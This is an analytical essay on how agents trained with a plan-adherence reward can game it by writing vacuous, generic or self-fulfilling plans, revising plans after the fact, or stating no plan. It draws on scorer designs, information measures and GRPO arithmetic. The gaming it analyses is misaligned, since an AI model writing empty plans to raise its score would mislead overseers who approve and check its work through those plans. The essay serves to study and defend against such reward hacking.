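# Vacuous and generic plans as a way of gaming rewards for plan adherence

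## What does it mean to reward an AI system for following its plan?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of an environment, such as a code repository or a web browser, and acts on it through tools. Many agents first write a plan that states which steps they will take and sometimes in what order. During training, developers can reward an agent for following that plan. If the model that writes the plan also benefits from a high score for following it, it can raise the score by writing a vacuous plan, one that nearly any course of action would satisfy. A generic plan, one that would suit many different tasks equally well, can have the same fault to a lesser degree, though it may still be useful.

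Take a small software task. A program reads the date 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while its users mean 3 April. An agent receives the bug report and writes this plan:

1. Open the file that contains the date parser.
2. Write a test that fails on 03/04/2026.
3. Change the parser so that it reads the day before the month.
4. Run the test to confirm the fix.

The planner is the model that writes the plan, and the executor is the model that carries it out. One model may do both. The executor's trajectory is the full record of its actions on the task. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) treats a trajectory as a sequence of actions and adds a verifier, which returns 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. For the date bug, the verifier could be a set of tests that the agent never sees.

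In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result: the parser works or it does not, whatever steps led there. An adherence reward rises with the match between the trajectory and the plan. A simple way to combine them is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \, A(p, \tau)$$

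where *p* is the plan, *τ* is the trajectory, *A* is an adherence score between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets how much adherence counts.

### Why an overseer would want plans kept

The date plan takes a few seconds to read, while the trajectory may include dozens of actions mixed with file contents and error messages. A person can check the plan far more easily than the work, and can object to step 3 before the system carries it out if some American customers depend on the old behaviour. Xu recommends separating the planner from the executor partly for this reason. In that design, the planner proposes steps with explicit constraints and success criteria, a person approves the steps with serious consequences, and the executor works under tighter permissions.

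The approval does little good if the executor then does something else, and executors often do. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write plans and passed each plan to an ordinary executor with nothing to enforce it. A run passed if a rule-based checker found every planned step in order, even with other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark, and runs with long plans passed least often.

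The idea of rewarding how a system works, and not only what it produces, did not start with planning agents. Ought, the organisation that started the AI research assistant Elicit, made the case for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and credited most of the thinking to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results, and every part changes in whatever way raises the score. At the other, they break the task into steps that people understand and supervise those steps directly. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

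Ought's practical argument is that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. A thirty-year forecast, for example, cannot be scored for thirty years. The safety argument is that outcome measures are proxies, and a capable system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job. An agent asked to fix the date bug could, for instance, add a special case for the one date it expects the tests to check.

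Ought also describes how parts of a system can lose their clear meaning when the whole system is trained on a single global score. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, contains a network that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all of MuZero's networks jointly to raise expected reward, so this network need not represent the game in a form people could interpret. A plan can lose its meaning in the same way. It reads like a statement of what the agent will do, but it will remain one only if the training signal depends on whether the agent does what the plan says.

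People disagree about how stable process supervision would be. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and a reader commenting on the post argues that maintainers of a process-based system would face strong pressure to switch to end-to-end training.

An adherence reward also checks less than Ought intended. Ought wanted supervisors to judge whether each step was the right thing to do. An adherence score only measures whether the step matches the plan, so whoever approved the plan has to judge whether the step was right. This is a sensible division of labour when the plan is precise and somebody has checked it, but when the plan is loose, nobody has judged the steps.

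### How a scorer measures adherence

The simplest method compares the two sequences position by position. Xu gives this formula for tasks where a reference plan exists:

$$\text{PlanAdh} = \frac{1}{\min(T, M)} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(T, M)} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = p_j\}$$

Here *T* is the number of actions the executor took and *M* is the number of steps in the plan. The term in the sum equals 1 when the *j*-th action is the *j*-th planned step, and 0 otherwise. An executor that carries out the four steps of the date plan in order scores 4/4 = 1. An executor that opens the file, immediately edits the parser and then runs a test scores 1/3, because only the first of its three actions is in its planned position.

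Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a more forgiving measure. They studied 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent under eight plan settings. The standard plan had four phases much like those of the date plan: navigate to the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. Their software sorts each action into a phase and computes three fractions:

- **Coverage:** the share of planned phases that appear at all.
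- **Order:** the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of all distinct phases, planned or observed, so that unplanned kinds of activity lower the score.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the fractions, so a high value on one can't fully make up for a low value on another. The table applies both methods to four invented runs on the date bug, with illustrative scores.

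| What the executor does | Position matching | Three-part score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all four steps in order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opens the file, edits the parser, runs a test | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Runs the existing test suite after opening the file, then does the rest as planned | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Opens the file and stops | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Position matching scores one harmless extra action as a near-total failure, because every later action shifts by one place. It also gives a full score to the executor that gave up, because it compares the two sequences only up to the end of the shorter one. The three-part score handles both cases better, but it works because the phases are broad. Two people who labelled 320 actions by phase agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software. It is much harder for a program to decide whether an edit to line 212 amounts to "change the parser so that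 it reads the day before the month".

Developers therefore often use an LLM judge to answer the question. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's plan or behaviour against written criteria. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of such judges, each of which answers one narrow question. Two of the judges deal mainly with plans, and both score from 0 to 3.

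The Plan Quality judge assesses the text of the plan against the request and the tools available when the agent wrote it. It may not count anything the agent did afterwards against the initial plan. A top score requires clear, actionable and necessary steps with enough detail to carry them out. The Plan Adherence judge reads the whole record and checks whether the executor completed each step. It accepts a departure from the plan if the agent explicitly justified it by something external and unforeseen. If the agent wrote a new plan midway, the judge scores the later work against the new plan. An omitted step counts as a failure even if the final result did not suffer.

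The adherence and quality scores can differ because, as Jia and colleagues note, an agent may strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem. For example, an agent that faithfully carried out a plan to translate the date program into another language could earn 3 for adherence and 0 for quality.

The validation of the judges used 117 recorded runs of a research agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing and other tools, with 59 of the runs kept for the final test. With scores grouped into three levels, the Plan Adherence judge matched the human score in 86.4% of the test runs, and the Plan Quality judge in 69.5%. The correlations with human scores were 0.92 for adherence and 0.67 for quality. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for adherence and 0.50 for quality. The Plan Quality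 judge was also less consistent when it scored the same run again, although an automatically rewritten prompt removed most of that difference.

So the judge of plan adherence is more reliable than the judge of plan quality, which gives a developer who wants a clean training signal a reason to prefer adherence scores. Other results make quality scores look even weaker as a safeguard. Oota and colleagues scored plans with a rubric modelled on Agent GPA and found almost no link between judged quality and success on simulated household tasks, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Their study also gives reason for caution about adherence, because two people judging whether 100 runs had kept the structure of their plans reached a kappa of only 0.35. This yes-or-no question was stricter than the one Jia and colleagues gave their judge, so the two figures do not conflict, but agreement clearly depends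 on what the scorer has to decide.

All of these figures describe agents that nobody had trained to score well with the judge. Goodhart's law, which was first applied to monetary policy, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. Ought expects the same in machine learning, because a proxy cannot fully separate what is good from what only seems good, and a strong enough optimiser will exploit the difference. With plans, the overseer wants to know in advance what the agent will do, but the adherence score measures only the match between a plan and a trajectory. An agent can improve that match by changing how it works or by writing a different plan.

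### Who writes the plan

Whether the agent can change the plan depends on who wrote it. In the standard setting that Liu and colleagues studied, people had written the four phases into the agent's instructions. The researchers measured adherence but did not reward it. If they had rewarded it, the agent could not have changed the plan and could have raised its score only by acting differently, for example by reproducing bugs that it used to patch straight away. Following the plan more closely could still do harm. In some runs, the agent obeyed the instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test and got stuck trying to satisfy it, while the same model fixed the bug when it had no plan.

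A fixed model can fill the same role as the human author. In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a system that writes research reports from web sources. Its plans are graphs in which some nodes hold search queries and others list the key points that a part of the report should cover. The researchers first trained the planner on the relevance and variety of its queries, the structure of its graph and its coverage of a list of criteria. They then froze the planner, generated the plans in advance and trained the executor, partly on whether each part of its output covered its key points. The planner's reward never depended on anything the executor wrote, so the planner gained nothing from choosing key points that were easy for the executor to cover.

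The situation changes when the planner itself earns the adherence reward. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, trained single models to answer mathematics problems in three stages: a "preplan" that analyses what kind of problem it is, a plan, and the worked solution. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \lambda_a R_{\text{adh}} + \lambda_f R_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_s R_{\text{sty}}$$

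The first term rewards the answer and the third rewards correct format. For the adherence term, an LLM judge scores how well the plan follows from the preplan. The judge compares two texts rather than a plan with actions, but one model writes both texts and is rewarded when they agree. Wang and Zhang warn that the model could satisfy this term trivially by writing a derivation into the preplan, which the plan would then easily match, so the last term penalises preplans that drift into derivation. *Plan Before Search* (2026) similarly rewards a search agent for word overlap between its planned sub-questions and its later reasoning, and caps that reward to discourage plain copying.

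The author of the plan gains by making it easy to follow only in this third arrangement. Wang and Zhang's shortcut relies on too much detail, but a planner for the date bug could also give too little, replacing its four steps with a single line: "Look into the problem, make the necessary changes and check that they work." An executor would satisfy that plan if it wrote the test first, if it wrote the test last, or if it left the parser alone and changed how the program displays dates.

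## How can a plan be followed perfectly and say nothing?

An executor violates a plan only by doing something the plan rules out or omitting something it requires. A planner can therefore protect its adherence score by ruling out less and requiring less. It can do this in several ways, and some of the resulting plans look quite professional.

### Forms of empty plan

The simplest way is to word the plan vaguely. Any edit to the date program completes a step such as "make the needed changes". A judge depends heavily on the plan's wording, as an example in the prompt that Jia and colleagues wrote for their Plan Adherence judge shows. In it, the plan began with a search for the official 85-page version of a 2023 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The agent skipped the search and tried to open a file at a path it had assumed. The judge can mark this as a failure because the plan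 named the search. If the plan had only asked for "the relevant report", opening the assumed file might have passed as an attempt to get it.

Other steps are clear, but no run could fail them. The report of the date bug is part of the executor's instructions, so "read the issue" is complete before the first action. "Open a file" is almost as certain to be completed. When Liu and colleagues removed phases from their standard plan, they kept navigation and patching because agents do both regardless of what the plan contains. Steps like these also inflate the score when a scorer reports the share of planned steps completed. An executor that completes two of four demanding steps scores 0.50. If the planner adds four steps like "read the issue", the same work scores six out of eight, or 0.75.

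A generic plan might read "find the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch". It fits the date bug and every other bug. Liu and colleagues used this as the standard plan in their experiments, and all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. But how much the plan rules out depends on the model following it. Without any plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through all four phases in most runs, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from navigation to a patch. The standard plan therefore largely describes what Devstral-small already does, but it adds steps that the DeepSeek models would usually skip.

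An escape clause can make a precise plan meaningless, as in "Write a failing test, change the parser and run the tests, or adjust as needed." The agent no longer has to justify departing from the listed steps to the Plan Adherence judge, because the plan allows it.

A planner that knows the executor's habits can write an empty plan in specific words. It can write "open the parser file, run the existing tests, edit the parser, run the tests again" for an executor that always works this way. Liu and colleagues unintentionally produced something similar. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran a repository's existing tests, although the standard plan did not mention them. Fidelity, the part of the score that falls when an agent does unplanned kinds of work, was between 0.80 and 0.84 for these two models under a plan that left the existing tests out, and 1.00 under a plan that included them.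 The longer plan did constrain Devstral-small on order, because it put the existing tests first, while the model ran them after navigation. The model's order score was below 0.80 under this plan, compared with at least 0.94 under the other.

A planner that may revise its plan can wait to see what the executor does and then write a plan that matches. Suppose the plan for the date bug was to change the parser, but the executor changes how the program displays dates instead. The planner then issues a new plan: "Change how the program displays dates." The Plan Adherence judge lists departures that came before a revision, but after a necessary revision, the agent only has to follow the revised plan exactly to get the top score. In the web research runs that Jia and colleagues studied, the search agents wrote a new plan after at most four tool calls, so they never had to follow one plan for longer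 than that. Frequent revision can be good practice. It makes the plan vacuous only when the planner revises it to match work the executor has already done.

An agent can also write no plan at all. DeepEval, a software library for testing applications that use language models, includes a Plan Adherence metric. An LLM extracts the task and the plan from the agent's recorded reasoning and compares them with what the agent did. According to DeepEval's documentation page *Plan Adherence*, a record with no stated or implied plan "passes by default with a score of 1". An agent with no plan also scores 1 in a mode where a specialised judging model answers three multiple-choice questions about the run, each of which has an option for an agent that states no plan.

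The same page warns that "an unexpected perfect score usually means your trace isn't surfacing reasoning". The metric may have found no plan because the trace left out the agent's reasoning. Adding the companion Plan Quality metric will not reveal the gap, because DeepEval gives that metric a default score of 1 as well. The judge prompt in Docs.rs' *nous-judge 0.3.0*, another package for scoring agents, also calls for a score of 1.0 when the agent stated no explicit plan. By contrast, Jia and colleagues require their judge to report when it cannot find a plan, and forbid it to reconstruct one from the executor's actions.

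A default score of 1 is defensible in a diagnostic tool, since an agent without a plan has not broken one. If the score were used as a training reward, the planner would receive the full reward for producing no plan.

### Measuring what a plan rules out

An executor would satisfy most of these plans without having read them, and this suggests a way to measure how empty a plan is. Run the executor many times on the same task with no plan. These runs form the unplanned baseline. Treat a plan *p* as the set of trajectories that satisfy it, and let *q* be the share of baseline runs that fall in that set. Plan content is then

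$$C(p) = -\log_2 q(p)$$

and the unit is the bit. A plan that every baseline run satisfies has *q* = 1 and a content of 0 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of baseline runs that the plan allows, so a plan with 1 bit allows half of them and a plan with 2 bits allows a quarter.

Here are two rival plans for the date bug:

- **Plan V:** Look into the issue, make the needed changes, check that they work.
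- **Plan S:** Write a failing test for 29 February, change only `parse_date`, run the full test suite.

The function `parse_date` turns text into a date. The February test exposes the bug because the faulty program reads the month first, and 29/02/2028 makes no sense to a program that takes 29 as the month. As an illustration, suppose that 98 of 100 baseline runs satisfy plan V, while the other two give up before changing anything. Suppose that 10 of the 100 satisfy plan S. Then

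$$C(V) = -\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}, \qquad C(S) = -\log_2 0.10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}.$$

Both plans can earn a perfect adherence score, but an overseer learns more from a perfect score on plan S. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the executor is equally likely to have followed the plan or to have ignored it and worked as usual. An executor that follows plan V always satisfies it, and one that ignores plan V satisfies it 98% of the time. A perfect score therefore raises the probability that the executor followed the plan from 50% to only 50.5%. For plan S, a perfect score raises it to 91%. In each case, a perfect score is 1/*q* times as likely from an executor that follows the plan as from one that ignores it, and plan content is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio.

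The value of *q* depends on the executor, the task and the scorer's criteria for satisfying a plan. It has to be estimated from runs made without the plan. If a developer included runs in which the executor had read plan S, an executor that follows instructions closely would make the plan look empty.

### Popper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel

Karl Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a statement has more content the more it forbids, writing of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". He used this idea to separate scientific theories from statements that no experience could refute. By this test, "It will rain here tomorrow" is an empirical statement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. He defined the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it.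 A plan with an escape clause has the same defect as the "rain or not rain" forecast, because no trajectory would contradict it.

Popper compared the content of two statements only when the potential falsifiers of one included all those of the other. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "All planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a kind of ellipse, so any orbit that is not an ellipse contradicts both statements. Plan S likewise has more content than plan V, whatever the executor's habits, because any run that satisfies S also satisfies V. But this method can't rank plan S against a plan to replace the parser with an outside library, because each allows runs that the other forbids. In a later note, Popper held that any scale for comparing all statements must contain an arbitrary element from outside logic. For plan content, that element is the baseline, so two developers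 with different executors may correctly get different values for the same plan.

Popper also faced an objection that resembles the problem of rewritten plans. Scientists can always rescue a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption or changing a definition. Popper agreed that logic allows this, so he proposed a methodological rule that forbids it. Similarly, nothing in the text of a plan prevents a convenient revision. The developer has to prevent it, for instance by scoring the work against a frozen plan, the version that existed before execution.

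Philosophers as well as engineers have used a logarithm to measure information. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) set out to measure how much information a sentence's meaning carries, at a time when the theory of communication deliberately ignored meaning. Their running example is a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 complete descriptions of the group. The sentence "*a* is a young male and *b* is a young female" is true in four of these descriptions, and the 60 it excludes make up its content.

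They proposed two numerical measures, both of which depend on the sentence's logical probability *m*:

$$\text{cont} = 1 - m, \qquad \text{inf} = -\log_2 m$$

If all 64 descriptions have equal weight, the census sentence has *m* = 4/64, a cont of 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits. A sentence that excludes only one description has an inf of about 0.02 bits, which is close to the content of plan V.

Plan content uses the formula for inf with *q* in place of *m*, which gives −log₂ *q*. Plan S, which 1 in 10 baseline runs satisfies, gets 3.3 bits, and a plan that only 1 in 100 satisfies gets 6.6 bits. On the cont scale, which is 1 − *q*, the two plans would score 0.90 and 0.99, a small difference given that the second plan allows only a tenth as many runs.

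Carnap and Bar-Hillel introduced inf so that the information in independent sentences would add up, and the same can be done for the steps of a plan. Suppose that one in five baseline runs writes the February test, five in eight change only `parse_date`, four in five run the full test suite, and these choices are independent. The steps then have about 2.3, 0.7 and 0.3 bits, which add up to the 3.3 bits of plan S. Most of that information comes from the February test, because it is the least common step. If steps occur together less often than they would if independent, their combination has more bits than the sum. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example, two sentences each allow half of 64 possibilities, but only one possibility is allowed by both, so each sentence has 1 bit and the two together have 6.

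They also proved that adding a requirement never lowers inf and adding an alternative never raises it. For example, ten independent claims, each with an even chance of being true, have 10 bits when joined by "and" but only 0.0014 bits when joined by "or". A detailed plan loses information in roughly the same way when the planner appends "or any other suitable approach".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned logical probabilities to sentences before any observation, whereas *q* is a frequency in actual runs. Plan content is closest to relative information in their theory, which is the amount a sentence adds to what the receiver already knows. It measures what the plan adds for somebody who already knows how the executor usually behaves.

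Most overseers don't know how an agent behaves by default, so they may learn a good deal from a plan with no content beyond a description of that behaviour. Carnap and Bar-Hillel similarly allowed that "17 × 19 = 323" could be news to a particular person, though it has no semantic information in their sense. An accurate description of the default behaviour can help someone decide whether to let the agent start, but an executor's following it is no evidence that the plan affected the work.

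#### The trouble with contradictions

If a statement has more content the more it forbids, a contradiction has the most content. No run can satisfy the plan "change `parse_date` and leave every file untouched", so *q* = 0 and the plan's content is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence, calling a contradiction "too informative to be true". Popper also gave contradictions the highest degree of falsifiability, but excluded them from science by requiring theories to be consistent.

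Some philosophers found neither answer satisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes an alternative from Luciano Floridi, who counts only true statements as information. Floridi measures a statement's distance *Θ* from the situation it is about, on a scale from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a tautology, and sets its informativeness at 1 − *Θ*². Contradictions and tautologies both score 0, contradictions because they are inaccurate and tautologies because they are vacuous. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's measure does not remove the paradox.

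The dispute matters less for plans, because an executor can't carry out a contradictory plan, and so the plan can't get a perfect score for adherence. A more practical lesson is that a plan with more content isn't necessarily better. A plan to edit the parser one letter at a time, starting from the end of the file, is consistent and would have enormous content, but it is a bad plan.

An imperfect score can also be more informative than a perfect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. A forecast of 201 guests is false but more informative than the true forecast of between 100 and 200. Similarly, an executor with plan S might write the February test, run the full suite and change a helper function as well as `parse_date`. It has followed two of the three steps, but the overseer still knows more about the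 work than they would from a perfect score on plan V.

### Vague, generic, vacuous and self-fulfilling

"Generic", "vacuous", "vague" and "self-fulfilling" describe different faults in a plan, though people tend to use the words interchangeably. A generic plan suits many tasks, and a vacuous plan excludes almost no baseline runs. A plan is vague if its wording leaves open which actions would satisfy it. It is self-fulfilling if it describes what the executor would do anyway, or if the planner revised it to match what the executor had done. The table sorts some invented plans for the date bug by these faults.

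| Plan | Vague | Generic | Vacuous | Self-fulfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole date parser in a cleaner style | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write a failing test before any edit, change one function, run the full test suite | No | Yes | No | No |
| Do not delete any of the twelve months | No | No | Yes | No |
| A list of the executor's exact edits, written after it made them | No | No | No | Yes |
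| Plan V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan S | No | No | No | No |

The plan to rewrite the parser is vague, since two people might disagree about whether a parser is "cleaner". It is not vacuous, because most baseline runs would make a small correction and leave the rest of the parser alone. The plan with the failing test would suit thousands of other bugs, but it still excludes every run that edits first and tests later. The rule about the twelve months is precise and specific to dates, but it is vacuous because no sensible run would break it and it describes no part of the work.

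The list written after the edits shows a limit of the content measure. Few baseline runs would make exactly those edits, so the formula would give the list a high content score. The executor would also appear to have followed the list perfectly. Both results would be misleading because the plan did not exist when the executor made its choices. A developer therefore has to measure content and adherence on a version of the plan written before the work began.

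### When a good plan commits to little

A plan may leave details open for legitimate reasons. A detailed plan for the date bug would be a guess if the planner hasn't determined whether the program reads dates in one function or in twelve, or whether the fault is in a third-party library.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a model to plan when it lacks some of the facts. In conservative reasoning, the plan goes only as far as verified facts support and ends at an intermediate goal, while in aggressive reasoning it continues to the final goal. One of the planning prompts in *Learning When to Plan* (2025) is conservative in this sense. It instructs the model to check whether critical information is missing and, if so, to plan how to gather it before the main task. The prompt also calls for a fairly brief plan.

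A conservative plan for the date bug might be "Find every function that reads dates, and change nothing until the list is complete." This plan leaves the fix open but rules out an early edit. If, again for illustration, 15% of baseline runs would wait that long, the plan has 2.7 bits of content, almost as much as plan S. Plan V covers the whole task but excludes almost nothing. The number of steps in a plan and how much of the task they cover are therefore poor guides to whether it is empty.

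Short plans are also easier to follow. Oota and colleagues found that on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 preserved the structure of its plan in 39% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 6% when it had more than ten. The longer plans may have belonged to harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, writing shorter plans could help a planner whether its goal is to give its overseer a reliable forecast or only to get a high adherence score.

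Different tasks also call for different degrees of commitment. Oota and colleagues compared plans the executor had to follow without revision, plans it revised after each step, plans divided into subgoals, and a method that tried several plans and chose the best resulting run. Trying several plans worked best on simulated household tasks, while plans with subgoals worked best on software repair. Extra commitments can also do harm. When Liu and colleagues added existing tests to the start and end of the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs. They suggest that the long test output at the start led the model to work on setting up the test environment instead of finding the fault.

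Some honest plans will have almost no content by any measure. If the task is to correct a spelling mistake in an error message, every baseline run will correct it, so an accurate plan can only describe what the executor would have done anyway. If the code is completely unfamiliar, the best opening plan may be to look around, which every run does too.

A plan with little content is therefore not proof of gaming. A developer who suspects gaming would need to know what information the planner had, and whether it writes fuller plans from the same information when adherence does not count towards its reward.

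## Why would training favour plans that say little?

When adherence counts towards the reward, a planner can earn more with the worse of two plans. Suppose, for illustration, that the executor fixes the date bug in 70% of runs with plan S, which names a test to write and a function to change. With plan V, which only asks it to look into the issue and make the needed changes, it fixes the bug in 65%. Suppose also that the executor satisfies plan S in 60% of runs and plan V in 98%. If the reward is success plus *λ* times adherence, the expected rewards are

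$$R(S) = 0.70 + 0.60\lambda, \qquad R(V) = 0.65 + 0.98\lambda.$$

Plan V earns more once 0.38*λ* exceeds 0.05, which happens when *λ* passes about 0.13.

| *λ* | Reward for plan S | Reward for plan V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A weight of 0.2 is enough to reverse the ranking, even though it makes perfect adherence worth only a fifth as much as a correct fix.

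The crossover is the gap in success divided by the gap in adherence. If plan S raised success by 20 points instead of five, *λ* would have to exceed 0.53 to favour plan V. If plan S did not raise success at all, any positive *λ* would favour plan V. Five points may be an overestimate. Oota and colleagues ran an ordinary executor with and without a plan, using three models on four benchmarks, and the plan changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points. A vacuous plan is much like no plan, so a specific plan may add little success to offset its lower adherence.

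The adherence gap depends on both the executor and the wording of the plan. Suppose the executor follows the plan with probability *f* and otherwise works as it would without one. It then satisfies the plan with probability

$$A = f + (1 - f)\,q,$$

where *q* is again the share of unplanned baseline runs that satisfy the plan. Plan S has a *q* of 0.10, so an adherence of 0.60 means that the executor follows it in about 56% of runs. Plan V has a *q* of 0.98, so an executor that ignores it completely still scores 0.98. Adherence can't fall below *q* in this model, and the planner controls *q* through its choice of words.

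### Training the executor, the planner or both

When developers train only the executor, it cannot change the plan, so an adherence reward can only raise *f*. The executor has a lot to learn with plan S, where its score can rise from 0.60 to 1, but almost nothing to learn with plan V. The main danger is that the executor learns to obey bad plans. *WebAnchor* (2026) avoids this by leaving adherence out of the executor's reward, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. This executor has a reason to follow a plan only when doing so helps it answer correctly.

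When developers train only the planner, the executor's behaviour is fixed. The planner can raise *f* honestly by writing clearer steps or by leaving out steps that the executor can't carry out. This is a good reason to use an adherence reward, because a plan that nobody can follow is of little use. But the planner can also raise *q* by committing to less, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Writing a clearer plan for the date bug requires some knowledge of the repository, while vague wording works on any task.

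The planner gains less from vagueness when the executor follows plans well. Each point that the planner adds to *q* adds 1 − *f* points to adherence, which is 0.44 of a point with an executor that follows the plan in 56% of runs. If the executor followed plan S in 94% of runs, the plan's adherence would be about 0.95, and *λ* would have to reach 1.67 before plan V received a higher reward, provided the success rates stayed the same. This is a reason to train the executor first. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains its executor to follow plans from a frozen planner before training the planner, though it does so to improve cooperation between the two.

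When developers train the planner and executor together, each can adapt to the other. The executor may learn to follow specific plans, so that vague ones no longer earn more reward. Or the executor may settle into one routine for every bug while the planner learns to describe that routine. The plans would then look precise and be followed perfectly, but have almost no content. Either result could be stable. If a single model writes and executes the plan and receives one reward for the whole attempt, training reinforces both the plan's wording and the actions, regardless of which produced the match.

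### What happens within a group of attempts

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. The advantage of attempt *i*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

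where *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group.

Suppose four attempts at the date bug all succeed, with *λ* = 0.2. Two use plan V and satisfy it. The other two use plan S, and one of them breaks it. The three attempts that satisfy their plans each get a reward of 1.2 and an advantage of +0.58. The attempt that breaks plan S gets a reward of 1.0 and an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces plan V twice, while it reinforces plan S once and discourages it once, three times as strongly.

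The weight *λ* has no effect on these advantages. When all attempts have the same outcome, the differences in reward and the standard deviation are both proportional to *λ*, so it cancels. The crossover at 0.13 therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only when success varies within the group.

Groups with identical outcomes are common on easy and very hard tasks. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* for a group of *G* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. With eight attempts and a success rate of 95%, 66% of groups have identical outcomes. In these groups, only adherence determines which plans training reinforces. Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, and in those a small *λ* keeps adherence's effect on the update small.

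The adherence term stops favouring vague plans once the executor satisfies every plan in the group, but it does not then favour specific ones. Suppose two attempts satisfy plan V and two satisfy plan S. Every reward includes the same *λ*, which disappears when training subtracts the average, so plan S gets no credit for its 3.3 bits of content. If all four attempts also fix the bug, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, the only remaining influence is the KL penalty, an optional term that discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty may preserve some of the model's original way of planning, but it does not reward plans for being specific.

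Success can still favour plan S, but the difference is hard to detect. With the illustrative success rates of 70% and 65%, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 700 attempts with each plan. With adherence rates of 98% and 60%, it does so after about seven. If the planner has stopped writing specific plans, no attempt in the group has one, so training can't reveal that they work better.

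Research on other combinations of rewards suggests that this is a general weakness. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified choice between an action that reliably earns a side reward and one that can earn the main reward but often fails to. They proved that, if the two rewards count equally, GRPO's average updates lead to the reliable action, even if the model is initially more likely to choose the other one. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for correct and short answers. When the rewards were added together, the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Lowering the weight on the side reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that worked for one model size failed at another.

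A system can easily earn a reward for following an empty plan, as it can for being brief, but unlike brevity, following an empty plan does not interfere with correct work. The system could keep fixing bugs while its plans became emptier. A developer who tracked only success and adherence would see nothing wrong, so this failure may be harder to notice than those Li and colleagues produced.

Their remedy would also help less here. If the developer counted adherence only in successful runs, and success and adherence were independent, plan S would earn 0.70 + 0.42*λ* and plan V 0.65 + 0.637*λ*. A planner could still gain from vagueness, but only when *λ* was above 0.23 rather than 0.13. *Plan Before Search* does nearly the opposite and rewards the match between plan and reasoning only when the answer earns nothing, so a correct run gains nothing from an easy plan.

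Another remedy could make the problem worse. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds several rewards, the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on training. They trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, and it eventually stopped using Japanese characters, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in one example. They corrected the imbalance by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. If a developer did this with success and adherence, *λ* would cancel in every group, and adherence would count as much as success, however little weight the developer meant to give it.

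### Which plans would an adherence reward select?

The study by Oota and colleagues allows a rough test of this argument on real agents. They used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and four benchmarks: 134 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They repeated most runs with three random seeds.

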